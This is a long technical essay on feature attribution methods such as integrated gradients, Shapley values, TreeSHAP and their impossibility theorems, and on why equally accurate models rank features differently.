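Changing how the inputs are encoded can have a similar effect. Suppose a model scores two-pixel pictures as 3 × first pixel + second pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. A picture whose first pixel is black and second pixel is white scores 1. If black is instead encoded as −1 and white as 0, adding a constant of 4 to the model keeps every picture's score the same.

The gradient is (3, 1) under both encodings. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input give scores of (0, 1) under the first encoding and (−3, 0) under the second, so the second pixel gets all the credit in the first case and none in the second.

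In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues ran this test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They built a second network for images in the −1 to 0 encoding, with the same weights but adjusted constants in its first layer. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and made identical predictions.

Plain gradients were the same for both networks, as were the results of Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which trace the input patterns that activate a network. Gradient times input gave different results for the two networks, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the layers in proportional shares, also gave different results because it too uses zero as its reference point.

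Zero represents a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so in the two-pixel example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also change from (0, 1) to (−3, 0). Both results are correct, because the white second pixel adds 1 to the score relative to an all-black image, and the black first pixel subtracts 3 relative to an all-white one. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the baseline was black in both encodings and the heat maps matched.

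They then found a shift for which this baseline also failed. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with compensating constants, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients heat maps for every baseline they tried. The shift turns a black image into a checkerboard, so a uniform image in the darkest value no longer represents black. If they had added the checkerboard to the baseline too, the difference between input and baseline would not have changed, and neither would the attributions.

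*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this requirement affine scale invariance. Attributions should stay the same when the analyst changes a feature's unit or zero point in the model, the input and the baseline together. For example, a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients satisfy this condition, so the 2017 experiment is better evidence against choosing a baseline by its numerical value than against the method.

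### Units and standardised weights

Suppose a model predicts shop rents from the width of the shopfront, with a weight of 2 per metre, and the number of floors, with a weight of 1. If the analyst measures width in centimetres instead, its weight becomes 0.02 and the predicted rents stay the same. Ranked by weight, width is therefore first when measured in metres but second when measured in centimetres.

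Software often changes the units without the user noticing. Large numbers can make softmax calculations fail, so analysts rescale each feature before fitting. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, shows that dividing a feature by a constant multiplies its fitted weight by the same constant. Each feature has its own constant, so the ratios between weights change while the predictions don't. An analyst who has kept the constants can recover the original weights by dividing each fitted weight by its constant. This works for the two most common schemes, which rescale by the standard deviation or by the range.

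Many analysts deliberately leave the weights in standardised form, so that each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in its feature. This removes the arbitrary unit but makes importance depend on the spread of the data. In one of Erickson's simulations, the true weights are 4 for a yes-or-no feature, −1.7 for a skewed feature and 0.00006 for a feature with a standard deviation of 5,000. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about 2, −3.7 and 0.3. The skewed feature now ranks first, and the last feature is no longer negligible.

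The standardised ranking of our judge's features can change between datasets even if the judge stays the same. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 0.7 in two datasets, so its standardised weight is 1.4 in both. In a dataset of short replies, length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words, and the standardised weight for length is 1. In a dataset of essays, the standard deviation is 300 words, and the standardised weight is 3. Length accounts for more of the variation in the judge's index among the essays, but the judge is no more sensitive to each extra word there.

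Attributions that multiply a feature's weight by a difference in its value avoid the unit problem. If the first answer is 300 words longer, length contributes 3 to the index whether the analyst counts words or hundreds of words. The analyst then has to decide what to measure the difference from.

### What replaces an absent feature?

The two versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues tested on BMI differ in how they fill in the absent features. Both keep the known features at their actual values. The marginal (or interventional) version draws the absent features from the data regardless of the known values, while the conditional (or observational) version draws them only from cases that match those values.

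Suppose the model is f = x₁, and the data contain a second feature, x₂, that is an exact copy of x₁. Both have a mean of zero, and we want to explain an input where both equal 1. The average output is:

| Known features | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5.

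When the correlation is weaker, features split credit only partially. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed features and an input of (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The ratio of x₃'s conditional value to x₂'s falls from 1.5 when the two features are independent to 1 when they are copies.

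The two versions also differ in which models they treat as identical. When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output for every input that occurs. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. The marginal values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), because the marginal version also uses outputs for inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. Someone can therefore determine the marginal values by running the model on made-up inputs, but not from a log of real inputs and outputs alone.

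### Who defends which version?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is the right one. The paper distinguishes a feature of a person or object from the number that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one number, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. This intervention on the program gives the marginal version and requires no causal knowledge of the world.

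In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and then approximated these with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues criticized this original justification for SHAP. They considered the approximation better than the definition and warned others against "improving" it.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extend a SHAP method to handle dependence and report more accurate approximations to the true Shapley values, which they define conditionally. But the accuracy of an estimate doesn't show which definition is right, and Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional one.

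The best argument against the marginal version is that it can test a model on impossible inputs, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. The model learned nothing from such cases, so its response to them may be arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem. It also reports that analysts found one variant the clearest of those they saw, even though that variant draws every absent feature independently and so produces even more impossible inputs.

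The conditional version also has a practical problem, because the analyst has to estimate which values go together. The simplest approach, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider, averages over the training cases that match the known values exactly. If each of a person's measurements is unique in the data, matching on any one of them leaves only that person in the average. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share. In their example, a linear model of diabetes progression uses only three of the ten features, but a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten attributions equal. Accepting near matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

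The dispute matters most in audits for discrimination. If a lender's model doesn't use a protected characteristic such as sex, but uses features correlated with it, the conditional version still gives sex some importance. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as misleading, since an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses sex. Chen and colleagues see it as a possible way to detect indirect dependence through correlated features, though they note that simpler checks for correlation would also work. Both are right, because the marginal version shows whether changing the entry for sex would change the output, while the conditional version shows whether knowing a person's sex helps predict the output.

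Neither version shows what would happen if somebody changed the feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that does, but it requires knowing how the features affect one another. In the example with the copy, if x₁ causes x₂, then changing x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₁ gets all the credit. If x₂ causes x₁, changing either one changes the output, and they share the credit equally. The data look the same in both cases, so the causal direction has to come from outside the data.

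### Which population to compare with

The scores depend on the reference distribution even if the features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional versions agree. In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference mean. When the first answer is 300 words longer than the second, length contributes 3 to our judge's index if the answers in the reference pairs are equally long on average, but nothing if the first answer in those pairs is 300 words longer on average.

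Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which two features that the model treats identically get different scores. The model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and both equal 2 for the input being explained. If 90% of cases have a 2 for the first feature and 10% have a 2 for the second, the features' attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal scores make sense, since the more unusual value does more to explain why this output differs from the average. Their reply is convincing if the scores are meant to explain that difference, but it also means that the scores are not properties of the model alone.

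### Decision trees with the same outputs

A decision tree's importance scores can depend on how the tree is built, even when the function, the input and the data are fixed. TreeSHAP, a fast method for computing Shapley values in trees, has a path-dependent option. With this option, when TreeSHAP reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

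Suppose a lender approves an applicant, with an output of 1, only if the applicant has both a job and savings. Half of past applicants had a job, half had savings and 40% had both. For an applicant with both, the two possible trees give these scores:

| Tree | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for a job first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Checks for savings first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The trees approve exactly the same people, but the ranking reverses. In the first tree, when job status is unknown, the applicant has a 50% chance of reaching the approval branch, even though 80% of past applicants with savings had a job. The tree stores only the overall share of applicants with a job, because it splits on job status before savings. Both the marginal and the conditional version would give each feature 0.3.

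*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar reversal with two trees whose splits also separate the data almost equally well by the usual measures. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which the same feature scores positive in one tree and negative in the other. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, which avoids this problem.

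### Which ratios and ranks survive

In this table, "survive" means that a change preserves all ratios and ranks between features, and "can change" means that neither is guaranteed to stay the same. Except in the first row, the scores are for a difference between two logits. The reference data undergo the same change as the inputs unless the baseline is fixed at zero, and a change of units does not shift the zero point.

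| Score | Logit shift | Input shift | Units | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a single logit | Can change | Survive | Can change | Not used |
| Gradient of a logit difference | Survive | Survive | Can change | Not used |
| Standardised weight | Survive | Survive | Survive | Can change with the spread of the data |
| Gradient times input | Survive | Can change | Survive | Not used |
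| Integrated gradients, baseline fixed at zero | Survive | Can change | Survive | Can change if the baseline does |
| Integrated gradients, baseline re-encoded with the inputs | Survive | Survive | Survive | Can change if the baseline does |
| Marginal Shapley value | Survive | Survive | Survive | Can change |
| Conditional Shapley value | Survive | Survive | Survive | Can change |

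## What can an attribution that sums to the output tell us about a model's behaviour?

A rejected loan applicant cannot tell from a negative attribution for income alone whether earning more would help. Nor can an auditor conclude from an attribution of zero for a postcode that the model ignores it. These limits remain even if everyone agrees on the attribution method and the reference distribution.

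Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure the causal effect of changing a feature only under assumptions that analysts rarely state.

### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if the attributions for an input x always add up to the output minus the reference output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the reference distribution

With a single baseline, the last term is the output at the baseline. For the pair in which the first answer is correct and 300 words longer, our judge's attributions of 2, 3 and 0 sum to 5. This equals the pair's index minus the index for two identical answers, which is 0.

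A method is linear if the attributions of a sum of models add up. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, need this only for additive models, which have the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ). In such a model, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. A model with one feature gives that feature the entire difference from the reference output, so the two properties together imply

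φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference distribution

Marginal Shapley values satisfy both properties, and so do integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Plain gradients are not complete, since the judge's gradients are 2, 1 and 0.5 regardless of its index. Conditional Shapley values are complete but can fail the linearity condition for additive models, because they credit an unused copy of a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the conditional version but leave the proof to future work.

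### A steep slope with no credit

Consider the model

f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The first term is 0 when x₁ is 0, rises to 1 when x₁ is 0.5, and falls back to 0 when x₁ is 1.

Integrated gradients averages the slope with respect to x₁ along the path from the baseline to the input. This slope falls steadily from 4 to −4, so the average is 0. The Shapley value for x₁ is also 0, because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the output the same whether or not x₂ has already changed. Both methods attribute 0 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂.

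The attribution to x₁ is zero, even though the output's slope at the input is −4 for x₁ and only 0.1 for x₂. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.46, while lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it only to 0.09.

If we replace the 4 in the formula with any other number c, the attributions and the output at (1, 1) stay the same, but the slope for x₁ becomes −c. Given only the prediction and the attributions, the identified set for the slope is therefore the entire number line, so we can't tell whether raising x₁ slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

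The attribution of 0 is still correct as a measure of how much the output changes when x₁ moves from 0 to 1. But the applicant is asking about the effect of a small change from where she is now.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen at any input and with any complete and linear method, if the class of possible models is rich enough. They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user chooses an input x, a feature j and a range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, with the other features held fixed. The null hypothesis is that the output follows some curve g₀ in that range, and the alternative is that it follows another curve g₁. For the loan applicant, g₀ might rise with income and g₁ might fall.

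The user sees the attributions φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, for whichever model following g₀ makes this chance lowest. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, for whichever model following g₁ makes that chance lowest. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on the attributions can beat this:

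specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It requires that the feature can vary continuously around xⱼ and that the reference distribution gives some probability to nearby values outside the chosen range. It also requires that the class of models contains functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, can represent such functions.

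The proof uses the formula for additive models. A feature's attribution depends on the average of fⱼ over the reference distribution, and so on values of fⱼ far from the input. The curve near the input leaves those values free. By tilting the straight pieces outside the range, we can therefore give the feature any attribution we like. Here are two models with one feature, an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a range from 0.9 to 1.1:

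| | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 0.9 to 1.1 | x | 2 − x |
| Output from 0 to 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.44x | 0.5 + 0.67x |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Output at the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any test must treat these two models alike. If it rejects the null hypothesis with probability h when given the value 0.5, it is right about the rising model with probability 1 − h and about the falling one with probability h. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1. Conversely, two models that are identical near the input can get completely different attributions.

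### From the worst case to the average

One bad pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, so it doesn't imply that users are wrong half the time about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result for an average over simple models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the reference values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally often. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an error rate of at least a quarter across a wider family of such models when the reference values average zero, as they do here.

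If the range around the input is small enough, the gradient distinguishes a model that barely responds to a feature from one that clearly does. Complete and linear methods can't guarantee better than guessing even then. How small the range must be depends on how quickly the model's slope changes, so the gradient's guarantee also relies on an assumption about the model.

### Tests on trained networks

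Bilodeau and colleagues then tried this on real data, using five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three standard image datasets. For each dataset they trained 10 networks from different random seeds, picked 20 test examples and computed attributions with five methods. To find the true behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy.

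The researchers set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user decides whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. In the spurious-feature task, the user decides whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varies more than in 80% of comparison cases. In the tests, the researchers compared either the attribution or its absolute size with each of 40 thresholds.

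SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) sometimes did much better, but failed in many cases. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Results were similar when the features varied by 1% to 50% of their range. The paper presents these results as curves of true against false positives, without a single summary figure for each method.

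Part of the recourse result probably comes from how the test uses the attributions. Even in a linear model, an attribution can be negative just because the feature is below the reference value. If the first answer is 100 words shorter than the second, length gets an attribution of −1 on our judge's index. Under the test, this would count in favour of shortening the answer further, although lengthening it would raise the index.

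This may also be why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, the average in the rescaled tabular data. No feature can be below its minimum, so the sign problem does not arise. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their test because published applications read attributions this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence against a reading that takes the baseline into account. The poor results on the spurious-feature task are harder to explain by the sign problem, because that test ignores signs.

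### Querying the model for the task

An analyst who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. In the example with slopes of −4 and 0.1, one query at (0.9, 1) returns 0.46, which shows that lowering x₁ raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then looking for a method that solves it directly.

They work out how many queries one such task needs. Suppose the output either stays at zero when a feature rises by up to δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. The analyst tries n random values in the range and concludes that the model is sensitive if any output is above zero. This never gives a false alarm, but it could miss a narrow spike. To rule out very narrow spikes, the analyst has to assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. A spike of height ε is then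 at least 2ε/L wide, and the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of hitting the spike, and five queries have a 92% chance of hitting it at least once. If ten features can vary together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance of hitting the spike requires about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features.

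These figures assume that the whole spike is inside the range. If the spike peaks at the edge, only half its width is inside, which reduces the success rate of five random queries from 92% to 67%. With ten features and a spike in a corner, the number of queries needed rises to about 22 million. For a single feature, five queries spaced 0.01 apart are certain to find the spike.

Attributions for many inputs also provide more information than an attribution for one. In the earlier example, x₁ has an attribution of 0 at x₁ = 1 but 1 at x₁ = 0.5. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discarding features with small averages. Discarding a feature is safe, in the paper's sense, only if the feature doesn't influence the output anywhere in the data. A small average alone doesn't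 establish this, because a feature with an attribution of 1 for one input in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average of only 0.001.

### Assumptions that make attributions informative

The theorem depends on a rich class of models, so an analyst who can rule out most of that class may learn a lot from the same scores. If the analyst knows the model is linear, they can find each feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the feature's difference from the reference mean. For our judge, an attribution of 3 for 300 extra words implies a weight of 1 per hundred words. This fails for a feature that equals its reference mean, as formatting does in that example, because its attribution is 0 whatever its weight.

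We can conclude less if we assume monotonicity, meaning that the output never switches between rising and falling as a feature increases. If a feature is above its baseline and has a positive attribution, the output can't be decreasing in that feature. The local slope could still be zero, because the output may have risen earlier and then levelled off.

An attribution can even have the wrong sign if the reference distribution has values on both sides of the input. Suppose the model is f(x) = x², the reference values 0 and 2 are equally likely, and the input is 1.2. The attribution is the output minus the mean output over the reference values, 1.44 − 2 = −0.56. It is negative although the output rises with x between 0 and 2 and the input is above the reference mean of 1.

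Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how fast the output can change is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. But such a limit can make particular scores informative. Suppose a model has one feature and a slope of at most 1. If moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 gives an attribution of 1, the slope must be 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends these limits to gradients and other kinds of explanation. It starts with all the functions in a class that give the right prediction at one input, then keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

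By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. We can give any such function the required gradient at the input by bending it only very near that input, which leaves its values at the other points in a sample unchanged. Gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because small ripples can have any slope. They become informative if the functions have small gradients and little curvature. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

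This is consistent with the success of gradients in Bilodeau and colleagues' local task. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change at one input, while Günther and colleagues measure what it reveals about the rest of the function. They suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust a model is, or provide explanations guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity, building attributions from those of simple functions that equal 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring the internal parts of a language model, has neither property. It uses the scores to decide which parts to keep, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change that decision. The differences between its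 scores therefore have a meaning, but their sum and ratios don't. Such methods are outside the theorem, but that alone is no evidence that they predict behaviour any better. (A separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns rankings of collinear features.)

### Relevant features with a score of zero

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so the theorem, which needs a feature with a continuous range, doesn't directly cover this case. But the same inference can fail for yes-or-no features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of small examples, including this one:

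| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0 when we know neither feature, 1 when we know only x₁, 2 when we know only x₂, and 1 when we know both. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 1 and adding it second lowers it by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 2 and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 1. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, even though knowing x₁ is enough to determine the output.

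The precise definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when we remove any of its members. In the table, the only such set contains x₁ alone, so x₂ is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began this line of work with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One example returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ otherwise. At the input (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0. Their *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) includes a function of four features in which an irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 1/12 and a relevant one has a value of 0.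 Huang and Marques-Silva prove that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three.

These examples treat class labels as numbers, which critics could object to, so Létoffé and colleagues extended the results to models with numerical outputs, including smooth models. The proofs show that such functions exist and are easy to construct, but not how often training produces them.

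A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The usual justification for Shapley values includes the rule that a feature with no influence scores zero. The table doesn't break this rule, because learning x₂ changes the average output when x₁ is unknown. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection because advocates promised a score of zero for features with no influence on the prediction, yet the highest score can go to a feature that is useless both for explaining the prediction and for changing it. The objection is mathematically correct, but many users would still read the scores as claims about relevance, as the critics argue.

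The dispute is about the value function, the quantity that the Shapley formula divides among the features. Suppose we replace SHAP's value function, the average output, with one that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the table, x₁ then gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. In general, every relevant feature gets a positive score and every irrelevant one gets zero, because learning another feature can never remove a guarantee.

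The new scores are hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no value function that respects relevance is likely to allow fast calculation, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. Deciding whether a feature is relevant in those circuits is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The new scores also add up to 1 instead of the difference between the output and its average, so they no longer show how much of the output each feature accounts for.

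## Why do equally accurate models rank the same features differently?

Two analysts can train models on the same data, score the features by the same method and get opposite rankings, even though both models predict equally well. This usually happens when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. Two models can then weight those features differently and still make nearly the same predictions.

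### Moving weight between correlated features

Suppose the price of a flat depends equally on its floor area, x₁, and its number of rooms, x₂:

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

Both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to them. A model with the true weights has a mean squared error of 1, and no model can do better.

Now take a model that gives area a weight of 1 + d and rooms a weight of 1 − d. Its predictions differ from the best ones by d(x₁ − x₂). The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2(1 − r), so the extra squared error is

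2d²(1 − r)

With d = 0.5 the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so area counts three times as much as rooms. With d = −0.5 the ratio is 1:3, at the same cost:

| Correlation r | Extra squared error for a ratio of 3:1 or 1:3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

At r = 0.95, an analyst who accepts any model within 2.5% of the lowest error can report either that area is three times as important as rooms or that it is only a third as important.

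The data determine how much area and rooms matter together (the sum of their weights) much better than how to divide the credit between them. Raising both weights to 1.5 adds 2d²(1 + r) to the error, which is 97.5% at r = 0.95.

This problem is milder than the one with the judge whose length and formatting differences were always equal. In that case, r was 1, so no amount of data could separate the two weights. When r is below 1, more data helps. A linear regression on n flats estimates d with a standard error of about 1/√(2n(1 − r)), or 0.1 for 1,000 flats at r = 0.95, and with unlimited data it would return weights of 1 and 1. But the set of models within 2.5% of the best doesn't shrink to a point with more data, because the 2.5% is a tolerance the analyst chose.

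Models within the tolerance can still all agree on the order if the true weights are far enough apart. If the weights differ by g, moving to a model with equal weights raises the loss by at least g²(1 − r)/2, and the models all agree only if this increase exceeds the tolerance. For a tolerance of 2.5% (0.025), the true weights must differ by more than 1 at r = 0.95, but only by more than 0.22 if the features are uncorrelated.

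### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The Rashomon set makes "equally accurate" precise. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define it as every model f in a chosen class for which

loss of f ≤ lowest loss in the class + ε

The set depends on the data, the class of models and the tolerance ε. An analyst who allows only linear models may get a different set from one who also allows trees.

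Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) used this set to define model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance over all the models in the set. They measured importance by permutation. For the flats, with r = 0.95 and ε = 0.025, shuffling the areas raises the best model's error by 2. For the other models in the set, the rise ranges from about 0.5 to 4.4. If area and rooms were uncorrelated, the range would be only 1.7 to 2.3.

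If the range lies entirely above zero, every good model in the class relies on the feature. This is true of area here, because a linear model that ignores area has at least 9.75% more error than the best one. If the range includes zero, at least one good model may not rely on the feature.

The importance ranges of two features can overlap even when every good model ranks the features in the same order. Suppose three good models score area at 2, 3 and 4, and rooms at 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The ranges overlap, but area comes first in all three models. To find out whether the order is fixed, an analyst has to compare the features within each model.

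Model class reliance also has sampling error. Donnelly and colleagues resampled a dataset of 124 observations with replacement 500 times and computed the Rashomon set each time. The sets contained anywhere from ten models to more than ten thousand. For one feature, the range of model class reliance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that good models can do without the feature and from the second that it is essential. The dataset is very small, so this is a severe test, but it shows that a range over good models is not a confidence interval.

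### One ranking for models that disagree

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 paper by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, turns the disagreement into a theorem. It defines three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
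- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions, which is about their sum.)

Suppose one good model scores area above rooms and another scores rooms above area. A complete ranking puts one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps the same order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's scores, so a ranking that is complete and stable cannot be faithful to both models.

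The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on collinearity, SHAP or even accuracy. If two rankings order a pair of features differently, no single ranking without ties can match both. The paper calls the proof deliberately simple. No theorem of this kind can establish how often good models disagree or by how much, which is what matters in practice.

The paper also shows that if the data and the training procedure treat two features symmetrically, and exact ties don't occur, each order turns up in half of all training runs. But exactly symmetrical features are equally important, so we should expect a random order when software has to rank one above the other. The paper adds that this remains true with infinite data. In a linear regression on the flats, the order would stay random as the sample grew, but both weights would approach 1, so the difference between them would vanish.

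The three authors are independent researchers, and the title page names no journal or conference, so the paper may not have been peer reviewed. They did check 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which revealed two contradictions in their original assumptions. Such a check protects well against errors of logic, but it can't show that the assumptions describe how real software trains models.

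### How often do retrained models disagree?

The paper's main evidence is a survey of 77 public datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds sequences of decision trees, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank its two features in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

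The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. It didn't measure how often the most important feature changed, although the introduction describes the 68% result that way. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, many of which may be correlated, so it has many chances to be counted as unstable. The survey classified 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features as unstable, compared with 93% of larger ones.

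The paper also calls 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is at the 10% threshold. But the paper also calculates that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so in a dataset with a hundred such pairs, seven or eight would be wrongly counted on average. The survey is good evidence that some correlated features swap places in most datasets of this kind, but weak evidence about the top-ranked features.

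In a well-known breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" both describe the size of the largest cell nuclei and have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models, their flip rate was 48%. Their average scores were close, at 0.940 and 0.901. Judging from the paper's figures, the difference between their scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.26 when the model was retrained, several times the average difference of 0.039.

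High correlation alone doesn't make two features swap ranks between models. Two other features in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places in only 2% of models, because one was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, including the borrower's age and the length of their credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86.

Some of the instability also came from how the researchers measured it. In the first breast cancer experiment, each model had its own test set, and 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. With one test set for all the models, the number fell to 102. Neural networks had 380 unstable pairs. Recomputing a single network's SHAP values 20 times with new random samples made only 47 pairs unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

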